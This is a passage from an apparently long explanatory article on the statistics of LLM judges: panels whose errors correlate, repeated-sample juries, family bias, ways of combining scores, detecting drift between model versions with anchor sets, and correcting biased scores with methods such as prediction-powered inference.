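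Disputed items make errors correlate even among people who don't confer, because everyone is more likely to miss the majority label on them. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. To see how much of the judges' correlation came from difficulty, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. The correlation dropped from 0.391 to 0.060. But human disagreement reflects only one kind of difficulty, and some items may be hard for language models in ways that people don't notice.

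The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, reached 71.8%. On two other inference datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating their error patterns with a standard statistical model, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges on any dataset. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

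A larger panel changes little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three collections and found that the panel was worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes by this measure. They also used a measure better suited to disputed items, which is how closely the panel's votes reproduce the split among people, such as 60% for one label and 40% for another. The 32 judges came about as close as a random sample of 2.3 to 3.75 people would. With unlimited judges of the same kind, the figure would rise only to between 2.4 and 4.0.

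Li and colleagues trace this ceiling to two parts of the error that more judges cannot reduce, because adding judges cancels only the differences between them. The first is the judges' average departure from the human labels, which corresponds to the average bias above. The second is the item-to-item variation that the judges share.

### Juries of repeated samples

Some developers build a jury by sampling one model several times. Yang, Hou and Yang tested this in July 2026 as part of a wider audit of judge reliability, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. Their main judges were four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. Three of the four datasets contained pairs of answers, and the fourth contained single answers with three possible grades.

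Replacing a judge with a larger or newer one seldom helped. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases, only two showed a reliable gain, both from the smallest Qwen model to the next. Better judges were less sensitive to the order of the answers, but MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed.

The researchers formed each jury by sampling the same model repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7, so that its answers could vary, and taking a majority vote. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, the errors of repeated samples correlated at 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax. By the formula above, five samples are equivalent to 1.02 to 1.05 independent votes for Qwen3 and 1.3 to 1.4 for MiniMax.

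The smallest Qwen model was right on 46.3% of the pairs with one sample, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This is a poor test of voting, though Yang and colleagues offer it as an example of how little a larger jury adds. Independent votes don't help a judge that is usually wrong. If five independent votes were each right 46.3% of the time, the majority would be right only 43% of the time.

Comparing predicted with actual accuracy is more informative. Predictions that treated the votes as independent typically missed by 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, a collection of 894 more ordinary pairs. Predictions that allowed for correlation missed by 0.8 and 0.4 points. The latter had an advantage because Yang and colleagues estimated the correlation from the same votes, but the difference is large enough to leave little doubt that the votes were far from independent.

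Juries that mixed model families but gave every judge the same prompt also did worse than they would have if the judges' errors were independent. Kohli similarly found that errors were almost as correlated between judges from different companies (0.39 on average) as between judges from the same company (about 0.44). The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

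#### A debate result that the logs cannot explain

The same audit included debates on LLMBar between two judges, with up to three rounds of rebuttal. When the smallest Qwen model debated one of three much stronger judges, accuracy rose 29 to 32 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. In debates between judges of similar strength, it rose 0.5 to 5 points.

Yang and colleagues warn against crediting these gains to discussion. A program extracted each verdict from the judge's text. When it failed in the first round, the system recorded a vote for answer A, and when it failed later, the system kept the previous verdict. If a weak model's first reply was unreadable and its next was a readable vote for another answer, the switch from A could look like persuasion. The researchers saved neither the original replies nor a record of which ones the program could read, so they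 can't tell how often this happened. They recommend storing both, along with the verdict from every round.

Even if the gains are real, debate may not be the best way to get them. GLM-5.1 reached 90.0% alone and 89.7% when paired with the second-smallest Qwen model.

### Judges that agree with one another but not with outcomes

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) compared judges' predictions with the results of A/B tests rather than with human opinion. In an A/B test, a company shows visitors one of two versions of a web page at random and records which one produces more sales or sign-ups. The judges saw screenshots of both versions and predicted the winner. Gemini 3 Flash and the more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74, and two different prompts for Flash agreed at 0.88, but each judge agreed with the real outcomes at only about 0.2. A panel of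 16 votes was worth roughly two independent votes, and mixing models or prompts made no clear difference.

Fifteen people who had run such tests showed the same pattern. They agreed with one another at 0.53 and with the outcomes at −0.03, which is no better than guessing. Dooskin concludes that experts and models share folk wisdom about what makes a good page.

Low agreement with outcomes doesn't prove that all of these judges had bad judgement, because a screenshot may not contain enough information to predict what visitors will do. Many of the recorded winners were also uncertain, as 148 of the 336 tests had not reached statistical significance. Even so, agreement among judges can't be taken as a sign of accuracy. A unanimous panel gave the same answer as in an earlier run in 31 of 31 cases, but its kappa with the outcomes was −0.10 on 33 unanimous predictions. That sample is too small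 to show that the panel was worse than chance.

### The case for varied panels

In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed judging with a panel of smaller models instead of a single call to GPT-4, then the usual judge. Their panel was Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The table shows how well each judge agreed with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, on whether answers to factual questions were correct.

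| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three smaller models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost a seventh to an eighth as much. Some of its lead on Natural Questions came from GPT-4's prompt, since telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa there to 0.725. In a more subjective test, the panel's ranking of chatbots had a correlation of 0.917 with the ranking from a large public vote, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4's ranking.

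The panel barely beat its best member on two of the sets and did slightly worse on HotpotQA. This fits Kohli's finding that a panel seldom beats its best judge. But the best member was Haiku on two sets and Command R on the third, and a developer without human labels can't know which to pick. The advantage of a panel is that it does nearly as well as its best member without the developer having to know which one that is.

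Varied panels also dilute biases that differ between judges, such as a preference for answers from a related model. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured this preference in four families of open-weight models. Judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, for 9,312 judgements in all. No judge evaluated its own answers.

Awuni and colleagues measured judges' bias toward their own model family by comparing the support that the same answers received from different judges. Gemma's answers got 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of their own family than from other judges. The difference was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, and 3.4 for Llama. A simpler measure, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, is distorted by answer quality. It made Qwen look biased by 16 points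 and Yi not biased at all, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to that judge. Accounting for this reduced the association between shared family and support by 61%, although that doesn't show that familiarity causes the preference.

In a panel of four equally weighted judges, one from each model family, a judge's average preference of 6.7 points for its own family adds less than two points to a candidate's support, and the opponent gets a similar boost from the judge in its family. This protection depends on both candidates having a judge from their family on the panel. When only one did, 18.5% of the results differed from those of the balanced panel. Some of these changes probably had other causes, because the judges were also very sensitive to the order of the answers.

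Choosing members that make different mistakes can improve a panel further. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members with models that erred differently. In all eight cases, the new panel's errors were more varied and it was more accurate, but only by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The added models ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy, while the removed ones ranked among the top six. Selecting members this way requires human labels.

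None of these results shows that varying the judges on a panel removes severity. Verga and colleagues report that the differences between the panel's estimates of models' accuracy and the human figures had a standard deviation of 2.2, the smallest of any judge. But a standard deviation, like rank correlation, is unaffected by an error that is the same for every model.

### Mean, median and trimmed mean

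A panel can limit the influence of one unusual judge by using the median, which is the middle score, or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. With three judges, the two methods give the same result.

| Panel | Scores | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One very strict judge | 1, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 3.6 | 4 | 4 |
| Three strict judges | 2, 2, 2, 4, 4 | 2.8 | 2 | 2.7 |
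| One accurate judge among strict ones | 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.2 | 3 | 3 |

In the first panel, the median and the trimmed mean remove the strict judge's influence. In the second, most judges are strict, and the median is less accurate than the mean. In the third, the only accurate judge's score differs from the others, so the median and the trimmed mean both discard it.

The Brazilian essays resemble the third panel. The twelve biases have a mean of −88, a median of −82 and a trimmed mean of −90. Trimming makes the result slightly worse because it removes the one lenient judge along with the harshest. Taking the median separately for each essay could give a somewhat different figure, but it is unlikely to be near zero because eleven of the twelve judges score low.

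The median is also less precise than the mean when no judge is unusual. If three judges make independent, normally distributed errors, for example, the variance of the median is about 35% larger. The median is therefore most useful when a minority of judges is sometimes badly wrong and the rest are roughly right.

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, uses the median verdict of three LLMs that check whether a model asked the right questions and addressed the right legal issues. Each verdict is yes or no, so if two judges say yes and one says no, the median is yes, while the mean is two thirds. On a scale from 0 to 1, switching to the mean would have changed scores for legal issues by 0.066 on average, and about half of them by more than 0.05. The choice therefore matters, but these differences do not show which rule comes closer to the scores of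 legal experts.

Zhang and colleagues also exclude a judge when the model under test comes from the same company, and then average the remaining two scores. This guards against favouritism but can make the result more sensitive to one judge's severity. Suppose two judges are right on average and the third scores 0.3 too low. The median of all three is close to the right level. If one of the accurate judges is excluded, the average of the other two is 0.15 too low, so the model loses points because of which company made it.

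When all the judges lean the same way, the choice of rule for combining their scores hardly matters. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, the researchers kept the mean for their strict medical panel because the median offered no clear advantage. They later used 300 scores from expert panels to calibrate the panel's scores.

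## Experiments that find the source of a scoring shift

When a group of judges scores too low, the cause may be the models, their roles, the discussion, or the rule that combines their scores. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one at a time and rescoring the same texts.

### The interaction effect

In the earlier example of the essay on banning phones, a strict judge's 2 and a lenient judge's 4 became a consensus score of 2.5, half a point below their average. This difference is the interaction effect:

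interaction effect = consensus score − (strict solo score + lenient solo score) ÷ 2

In the experiment by Song and colleagues, the effect averaged about −0.25 points on essays and −0.12 on summaries. The formula doesn't use human scores, so a developer can measure the effect on texts that nobody has marked. The developer needs human scores only to find out whether the lower consensus is less accurate.

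A bootstrap shows how much the average depends on which essays were sampled. With 600 essays, the researcher calculates the interaction effect for each one. A computer then draws 600 essays at random from the same 600, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and averages their effects. After 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of the averages form a confidence interval. If the effects had a standard deviation of 0.5 around an average of −0.25, for example, the interval would run from about −0.29 to −0.21, which excludes zero.

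Each resample must keep an essay's strict, lenient and consensus scores together, because a weak essay tends to get low scores in all three conditions. For SummEval, each resample should draw whole articles, each with all seven of its summaries, since summaries of the same article may share difficulties. Song and colleagues used 10,000 resamples to compare the accuracy of their conditions but published no interval for the interaction effect.

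### A factorial design

A factorial design tests combinations of several factors, here the judges' roles and what they can read. One model first scores every text alone with a strict, a lenient and a neutral prompt. It then plays both judges in four kinds of pair: strict–lenient, strict–strict, lenient–lenient and neutral–neutral. Each pair debates three times, once reading each other's scores and comments, once only the comments, and once only the scores. In another condition, each judge revises its scores the same number of times without reading anyone else's.

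All conditions should start from the same saved opening scores, so that later differences can't come from the openings. With four revisions, the experiment takes 114 calls per text, or 22,800 for 200 texts. Sunkavalli's audit made 110,571 calls for about $460, but its replies contained only scores. A debate with written comments would cost more per call.

The table lists the comparisons, including some that need further runs, and whether Song and colleagues made them.

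| Possible source | Comparison | In the published experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Two models alone with the same prompt | Yes |
| Role | One model alone with a role prompt and with the neutral prompt | Partly, since the plain summary prompt also asks for strictness |
| Repeated scoring | A judge's score after revising alone and its first score | No |
| Reading a like-minded judge | A pair with one shared role and the same judge revising alone | Partly, with neutral pairs and a solo judge that had a different prompt |
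| Opposed roles | The strict–lenient pair and the average of the strict–strict and lenient–lenient pairs | No |
| Visible numbers | A pair that reads scores and comments and a pair that reads only comments | Yes |
| Written comments | A pair that reads scores and comments and a pair that reads only scores | No |
| Wording of the roles | The original prompts and mirrored ones | No |
| Number of rounds | The consensus after each round | Up to four revisions |
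| Aggregation rule | Several rules applied to the same final scores | No |
| Which model has which role | Two models before and after they swap roles | Yes, but only the errors are published |
| Model version | The old and new versions alone with the same prompt | No |

#### Pairs with the same role

The strict–strict and lenient–lenient pairs split the interaction effect into a sum of two parts. The first is the average change in score when a judge confers with a copy that has the same role. The second is the difference between the strict–lenient consensus and the average consensus of the two same-role pairs.

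Suppose the total is −0.25. If a strict–strict pair scores 0.15 points below a strict judge working alone, and a lenient–lenient pair scores 0.05 below a lenient judge working alone, the first part is the average of the two shifts, −0.10. Opposed roles then account for the other −0.15. The published results for neutral pairs can't separate these two parts.

#### Mirrored prompts and altered numbers

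To mirror the strict essay prompt, the lenient prompt would have to tell the judge to presume quality and to score below 3 only with specific evidence of a flaw. Mirrored prompts may still move solo scores by different amounts, but the solo scores are subtracted when calculating the interaction effect.

The revision prompts need to be tested in the same way. The neutral pairs' revision prompt already permits changes in both directions, so a researcher could give it to the strict and lenient judges after their opening scores. If the consensus then rose to the midpoint, the original revision wording would be the likely cause of the drop. If the consensus stayed low, a stronger response to criticism would become a more plausible explanation.

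A cleaner test of the effect of visible scores would remove only the scores and leave other figures in the comments. A more direct test would raise or lower the other judge's displayed score by a point without changing its comments. If the judge reading it then moved its own score in the same direction, the displayed score would be an anchor.

#### Rounds, aggregation and role swaps

Some controls need few or no extra model calls. If the prompts don't mention how many rounds remain, an eight-round debate also provides the results for every shorter debate. Researchers can also apply a mean, a median or unequal weights to saved scores. With two judges the median equals the mean, so testing the median requires a third judge.

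Swapping roles shows whether a pair's consensus moves towards the strict judge or towards one particular model. Suppose the interaction effect is −0.35 when model A is strict and B is lenient, and −0.15 when they swap. The average, −0.25, is the pull towards whichever judge is strict. Each effect differs from that average by 0.10, which is the pull towards model A. It lowers the consensus when A is strict and raises it when A is lenient. This calculation requires each model's solo scores in both roles and works best when the gap between the strict and lenient scores is similar in both arrangements.

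Researchers should also calculate every effect separately for each model. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) added context and three scored examples to a rubric for school essays. On one essay question, GPT-4o's agreement with people about word choice rose from 0.45 to 0.55, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 0.55 to 0.51. These figures measure agreement about the order of essays, so they don't show whether either model became harsher.

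Huynh and colleagues bootstrapped the difference between conditions and widened the intervals when they compared three conditions. A large factorial design needs a similar correction because ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false finding about 40% of the time.

### Crossed designs and variance components

If one judge scores the first hundred essays and another scores the next hundred, their averages may differ because the essays differ. A crossed design avoids this by having every judge score every essay. Repeating each scoring then shows which disagreements between judges persist. In Sunkavalli's audit, every judge scored every Brazilian essay, which produced 35,172 sets of scores with none missing.

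Suppose judge A averages 3 and 4 on two essays over many repeats, while judge B averages 2 on both. B is 1 point harsher on the first essay and 2 points harsher on the second. The average gap of 1.5 points is the difference in severity. The half-point difference between each essay's gap and that average is a judge-by-essay effect, meaning the judges disagree about these particular essays beyond their difference in severity.

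A variance-components analysis estimates how much each kind of difference contributes to the total variation in scores. The typical sizes below are the square roots of Sunkavalli's variances, in points out of 1,000.

| Source | Share of variance | Typical size | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | 56.7% | 117 | Nothing needs to, if it reflects quality |
| Essay question | 3.5% | 29 | Comparing essays on the same question |
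| Judge | 16.7% | 64 | Correcting each judge's average |
| Judge by essay | 14.3% | 59 | Averaging different judges |
| Judge by essay question | 1.0% | 16 | Correcting each question separately |
| Repeat | 7.8% | 43 | Averaging calls or lowering the temperature |

The judge's share of 16.7% means a pupil's score depends considerably on which model marks the essay. A constant correction can remove that share but not the 14.3% from judge-by-essay differences, because a judge that is too harsh on one essay may be too generous on the next.

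Averaging three calls to the same judge cuts the 7.8% of variance that comes from repeated calls to a third of its size, but removes only about 13% of all the variance that involves the judges. The temperature setting of 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated calls, depending on the judge.

The essay share doesn't measure accuracy, because if all twelve judges overrated long essays, the analysis would count their shared mistake as a difference between essays. The shares also depend on the judges and essays in the sample, so the percentages may differ at another school. In an experiment that compares strict and lenient roles, the same analysis can include role as another source of variation and show whether a strict prompt lowers all essays' scores equally or some much more than others.

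### Severity in a Rasch model

Human examiners seldom all mark the same essays, so their raw averages mix severity with the quality of what they received. A many-facet Rasch model separates the two, provided that enough shared essays link the examiners. For two neighbouring scores, such as 3 and 4, it assumes that

log(probability of 4 ÷ probability of 3) = essay quality − judge severity − difficulty of the criterion − difficulty of the step from 3 to 4

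The "facets" are the things that affect a score, such as the essay, the judge and the criterion. Sunkavalli's version also has a term for each repetition and sets the severity of the human reference to zero.

Suppose the right-hand side is 0 for one judge, so a 4 is as likely as a 3. For a judge one unit more severe, the right-hand side is −1 and the odds of a 4 against a 3 drop to 0.37. If those are the only two options, the probability of a 4 falls from 50% to 27%. The twelve judges' severities spanned 2.72 of these units, called logits.

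The Rasch model gives each judge a single severity for all essays, but on two of the four English sets the judges were harsher on better essays. It also assumes that scores on different criteria are independent after accounting for the listed factors, and halo violates this assumption. Sunkavalli therefore used the model descriptively and checked its severity ranking against simple averages, which ranked the judges in the same order. When every LLM judge has scored every text on every criterion, the averages are often enough. The Rasch model is more useful when each judge or human rater has scored only some of the texts.

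### When a new model version changes the scores

A provider may replace a model while the developer's prompt and rubric stay the same. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays. In all five pairs, scoring changed by more than chance would explain.

| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
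| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two year groups would see scores fall by 133 points even if both groups wrote equally well. These comparisons used models on one hosting platform, so changes in the software that runs the models may have contributed to the difference.

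An anchor set, a fixed sample of human-scored texts, can reveal such a change. The developer scores these texts with both versions and tests whether the average difference is zero. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays, scored three times by each version, were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift required about 100 essays.

The difference between versions had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points across essays. Even at 47, the average over 20 essays has a standard error of 10.5 points, so a 19-point shift is less than two standard errors from zero. With 100 essays, the standard error is 4.7 points and the shift is four standard errors from zero.

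A developer can detect the change from the two sets of judge scores alone. The human scores show which version scores more like people do, and the developer can use them to recalibrate. The developer should save the old version's scores in advance, because the provider may withdraw that version. Sunkavalli learned that Claude Sonnet 4 had been withdrawn when all 12 requests failed in a routine check on a fixed set of essays.

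Agreement statistics detect shifts less efficiently. Weighted kappa clearly changed in four of the five comparisons, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it could stay the same when severity changed. Monitoring kappa on 20 essays detected the 133-point shift 77% of the time.

### Whether the product or the judge has changed

A company that monitors a chatbot usually scores new conversations every day. If the average falls, either the chatbot has become worse or the judge has become harsher. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these explanations by mixing anchor texts into the conversations being scored.

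In the main set-up, the current judge rescores one of 200 human-rated texts after every five new items. The monitor compares the gap between the judge's score and the human score with the average gap at the start. Since the texts and their human scores are fixed, a change in the chatbot can't affect this gap.

The monitor accumulates evidence as if it were making a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each anchor text. For a bet that the judge has become harsher, the multiplier is

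1 + bet size × (starting gap − current gap)

with the gaps rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the judge hasn't changed, the expected multiplier is 1, and the probability that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. With five criteria and bets in both directions, an alarm at 100 therefore limits the total risk of a false alarm to 10%, however often the company checks. An ordinary test repeated on a moving window after each new anchor score gave false alarms in 75% of unchanged streams on one dataset and 67% on the other.

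A second monitor tracks the scores of new items. If only this monitor raises an alarm, the method attributes the shift to the product. If the anchor monitor raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the second monitor's alarm, the method attributes the shift to the judge. This waiting period, called the guard window, gives the anchor monitor time to detect a harsher judge that has made the product look worse.

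Li tested the method on chatbot replies and on summaries of online posts, with 60 simulated streams per condition. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, scores rose slightly on nearly all criteria. The anchors detected the change in all 60 reply streams and in 50 of the 60 summary streams. The method attributed none of these changes to the product, partly because the product monitor is designed to detect only falling scores.

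The harder test gave the same judge a deliberately harsh prompt, with instructions to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Helpfulness scores for the replies fell by 0.152 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 0.6 points on the original 0-to-4 scale. The new scores still correlated at 0.90 with the old ones, so the prompt changed the level of the scores far more than their order. Overall scores for summaries fell further, by 0.230.

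With a guard window of 300 items, the method correctly attributed the scoring shift to the judge in 110 of 120 streams of replies and in all 120 streams of summaries. With a window of 50 items, it did so in 91 streams of replies and 115 streams of summaries. In half of these streams, the product had also become worse. Attributing the shift to the judge still counted as correct there, so a company has to recheck the product after correcting the judge.

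The method can be misleading when there are too few anchors. With 50 anchor texts and one rescoring every 20 items, it wrongly identified the product as the source of an artificial drop in the judge's scores in 98 of 120 streams of replies. The anchors also become outdated if people's standards change, and anchors that cover many topics may not reveal that a judge has become harsher on only one.

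### What an evaluation report should state

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes Google's October 2026 auditing guidance. The guidance recommends scoring the same output repeatedly, comparing judges with human experts using measures that correct for chance, and running at least two different models. It also recommends using a separate judge for each criterion to reduce halo effects.

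Kappa's correction for chance matters when most of the work is good. If 90 of 100 answers are acceptable, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time, but its kappa is 0. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, warn that exact agreement overstates how well judges tell good work from bad.

But a developer could follow all of Google's advice, as Lagonsin reports it, without learning how severe a judge is. A harsh judge can score consistently, two models can be equally harsh, and kappa doesn't show whether a judge scores too high or too low. A report on an LLM judge should therefore include the following.

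- **The judge:** the exact model version, the dates of scoring, the full prompts, the scale and the temperature.
- **The human standard:** who the raters were, how many scored each text, how far they disagreed, and how the researchers converted their marks.
- **The errors:** the average signed error with a confidence interval, as well as RMSE and rank correlation. Separate figures for each criterion and for weak and strong work show whether one correction could suit all of them.
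- **The consequences:** the shares of texts that wrongly pass and wrongly fail, if the scores will decide who passes.
- **The stability:** the variation between repeated calls, the effect of rewording the prompt, and the latest anchor results.
- **The group, if there is one:** every judge's solo scores, the original replies and scores from each round, the rule for combining them, and the interaction effect. The report should also give the results of a plain solo judge. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, a testing tool from the research organisation RAND, cite evidence that a simple judge with a rubric often does as well as more complex methods or better.

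## Ways to correct shifted scores

A developer who knows that a judge scores too low can often correct the scores with a few dozen human-scored texts. The method depends on how the scores will be used. Marking a pupil's essay requires an accurate score for that essay, but measuring how well a whole year group writes requires only an accurate average, so errors on single essays do no harm if they cancel out.

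### Correcting individual scores

The simplest correction is a mean offset. People score an anchor set, and the developer adds the average human-minus-judge difference to every later judge score. This corrects Judge A in the earlier four-essay example, but not Judge C, which gave 3, 3, 4 and 4 to essays that people scored 2, 3, 4 and 5.

Linear equating also changes the spread:

corrected score = a + b × judge's score

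With a = −3.5 and b = 2, Judge C's 3s become 2.5 and its 4s become 4.5, and its RMSE falls from 0.71 to 0.50. Two choices of b are common. Setting b to S_H ÷ S_J gives the corrected scores the same standard deviation as the human ones. Multiplying that ratio by the correlation r gives the slope of the regression line, which has the lowest RMSE of any straight line.

Equipercentile mapping replaces each of the judge's scores with the human score at the same percentile. If 30% of the judge's scores are 2 or lower, a 2 becomes the score that 30% of the human marks are at or below. The mapping doesn't have to be a straight line, so it can correct a judge that is harsh only in the middle of the scale, but only a few anchors determine each part of the curve.

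Sunkavalli tested all three on the Brazilian essays, in an analysis added after the pre-registered ones. Each of 200 random splits used 100 essays as anchors and 400 others for testing. The table gives the RMSE in points out of 1,000, averaged over the twelve judges. The other columns show the shares of all essays that Nova Lite wrongly failed and wrongly passed at the 600-point mark.

| Correction | RMSE | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
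|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear equating | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile mapping | 178 | 14% | 14% |

Most of the improvement came from the offset, and the trial was too small to distinguish its results from those of linear equating. The spread of the scores is enough to explain the poor result of equipercentile mapping, which Sunkavalli attributes to overfitting. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, and the judges' correlations with them average 0.515. Any method that gives the judges' scores the same spread as the human scores should have an RMSE of about 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.515)), or 177. A regression line should reach 180 × √(1 − 0.515²), or 154. Both figures match the trial's results almost exactly, which also suggests that its linear method was a regression.

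The regression line shrinks the spread of the corrected scores to about half that of the human ones, so few pupils get a very high or very low mark. RMSE doesn't capture this drawback. Equipercentile mapping keeps the full spread and passes the right number of pupils, because its wrong fails and wrong passes balance. After the offset, Nova Lite passed about 6% too many. With every method, at least 26% of the essays still fell on the wrong side of the pass mark, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve judges should make pass/fail decisions unassisted.

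Estimating an offset from more anchors hardly reduces the error. The RMSE was 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. If the errors that remain after a perfect offset have a typical size of s, an offset estimated from n anchors gives an RMSE of s × √(1 + 1/n). With s at about 159, this formula reproduces all three figures and gives an RMSE of 159 even for a thousand anchors.

Severity often differs between criteria, so each criterion needs its own correction. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that a simple linear correction suited most of its measures. The evidence for this was especially strong in retail conversations, where judge and human scores correlated above 0.9. The correction worked less well for measures on which the human raters were inconsistent, because it then depended on which rater supplied the anchors.

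One method needs no human scores. Language models produce some numbers more often than others, even when asked for a random one. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) measures this bias and adjusts the probability of each score to offset it. The method beat existing methods on four tasks with five models. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, and it can't correct a judge that scores low because it penalises weak arguments.

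### Correcting an average

An average is easier to correct, because the developer needs to know only how far the judge is off overall. People score a random sample of the items, and then

corrected average = judge's average on all items + average human-minus-judge difference on the sample

Suppose a judge gives 10,000 essays an average score of 2.90. Teachers mark 100 of them, chosen at random, and score them 0.59 points higher than the judge on average. The corrected average for all 10,000 essays is 2.90 + 0.59 = 3.49.

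If the judge scores n items and people score m of them, the variance of this estimate is approximately

variance of the judge's scores ÷ n + variance of the differences ÷ m

If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the first term is 0.64 ÷ 10,000, which is negligible. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.73, the second is 0.53 ÷ 100, or 0.0053. The square root of the total is 0.073, so the 95% confidence interval is 3.49 ± 0.14. The judge's severity has no effect on this margin, because a constant shift doesn't change how much the differences vary.

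Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents it as an alternative to building better judges, because the estimate is unbiased no matter how biased the judge is. This holds only if the sample is random. If teachers mark only the essays that pupils complain about, the average difference will be wrong for the rest.

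The teachers' 100 marks would give an unbiased average without any judge, so the judge is worth using only if it makes the estimate more precise. The plain method can even make it less precise, when the differences vary more than the human scores do. A tuned version avoids this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

corrected average = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on the sample)

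The judge's scores indicate whether the sample is better or worse than the whole collection. The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on them, from 0, which ignores the judge, to 1, which gives the plain method. When the judge scores far more items than people do, the best λ multiplies the variance by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and human marks. At a correlation of 0.5, typical of the Brazilian essays, 100 human marks become as informative as 133 would be without the judge. The equivalent is 196 marks at a correlation of 0.7 and 526 at 0.9.

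*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on people's choices between answers from Claude Opus 4 and three other models. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and the researchers used 10% of the human choices, 41 to 49 per pair of models, for calibration. In several cases, the 90% interval around the judge's raw win rate never contained the true value. The tuned method's intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 for the plain method. However, these judges were too weak to add precision, since by the usual formula the 41 to 49 human choices alone would have given an interval about 0.25 wide.

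For ratings such as 1 to 5, Chen and colleagues recommend replacing each judge score with the average human score of the items that received it, then correcting the remaining average difference. In their simulations, this gave narrower intervals than fitting a straight line when the relation between judge and human scores was curved.

### Correcting yes-or-no verdicts

When a judge only accepts or rejects, two rates describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of good answers it accepts, and specificity is the share of bad answers it rejects. If the true share of good answers is θ, the judge accepts a share

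p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, illustrate the correction with a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If this judge accepts 60% of the answers, the corrected estimate of the share of good answers is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.6, or 50%. Without correction, the judge overestimates this share when it is below 75% and underestimates it when it is above 75%, so the same judge can look lenient on one set of answers and severe on another.

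This correction still works when the share of good answers changes. Suppose the developer calibrates the judge on a set with 50% good answers, then applies it to one with 90%, and the judge accepts 84% of the new set. Prediction-powered inference would subtract the 10 points by which the judge was too high on the old set and get 74%. The formula gives (0.84 − 0.3) ÷ 0.6 = 0.9, or 90%, which is the true share.

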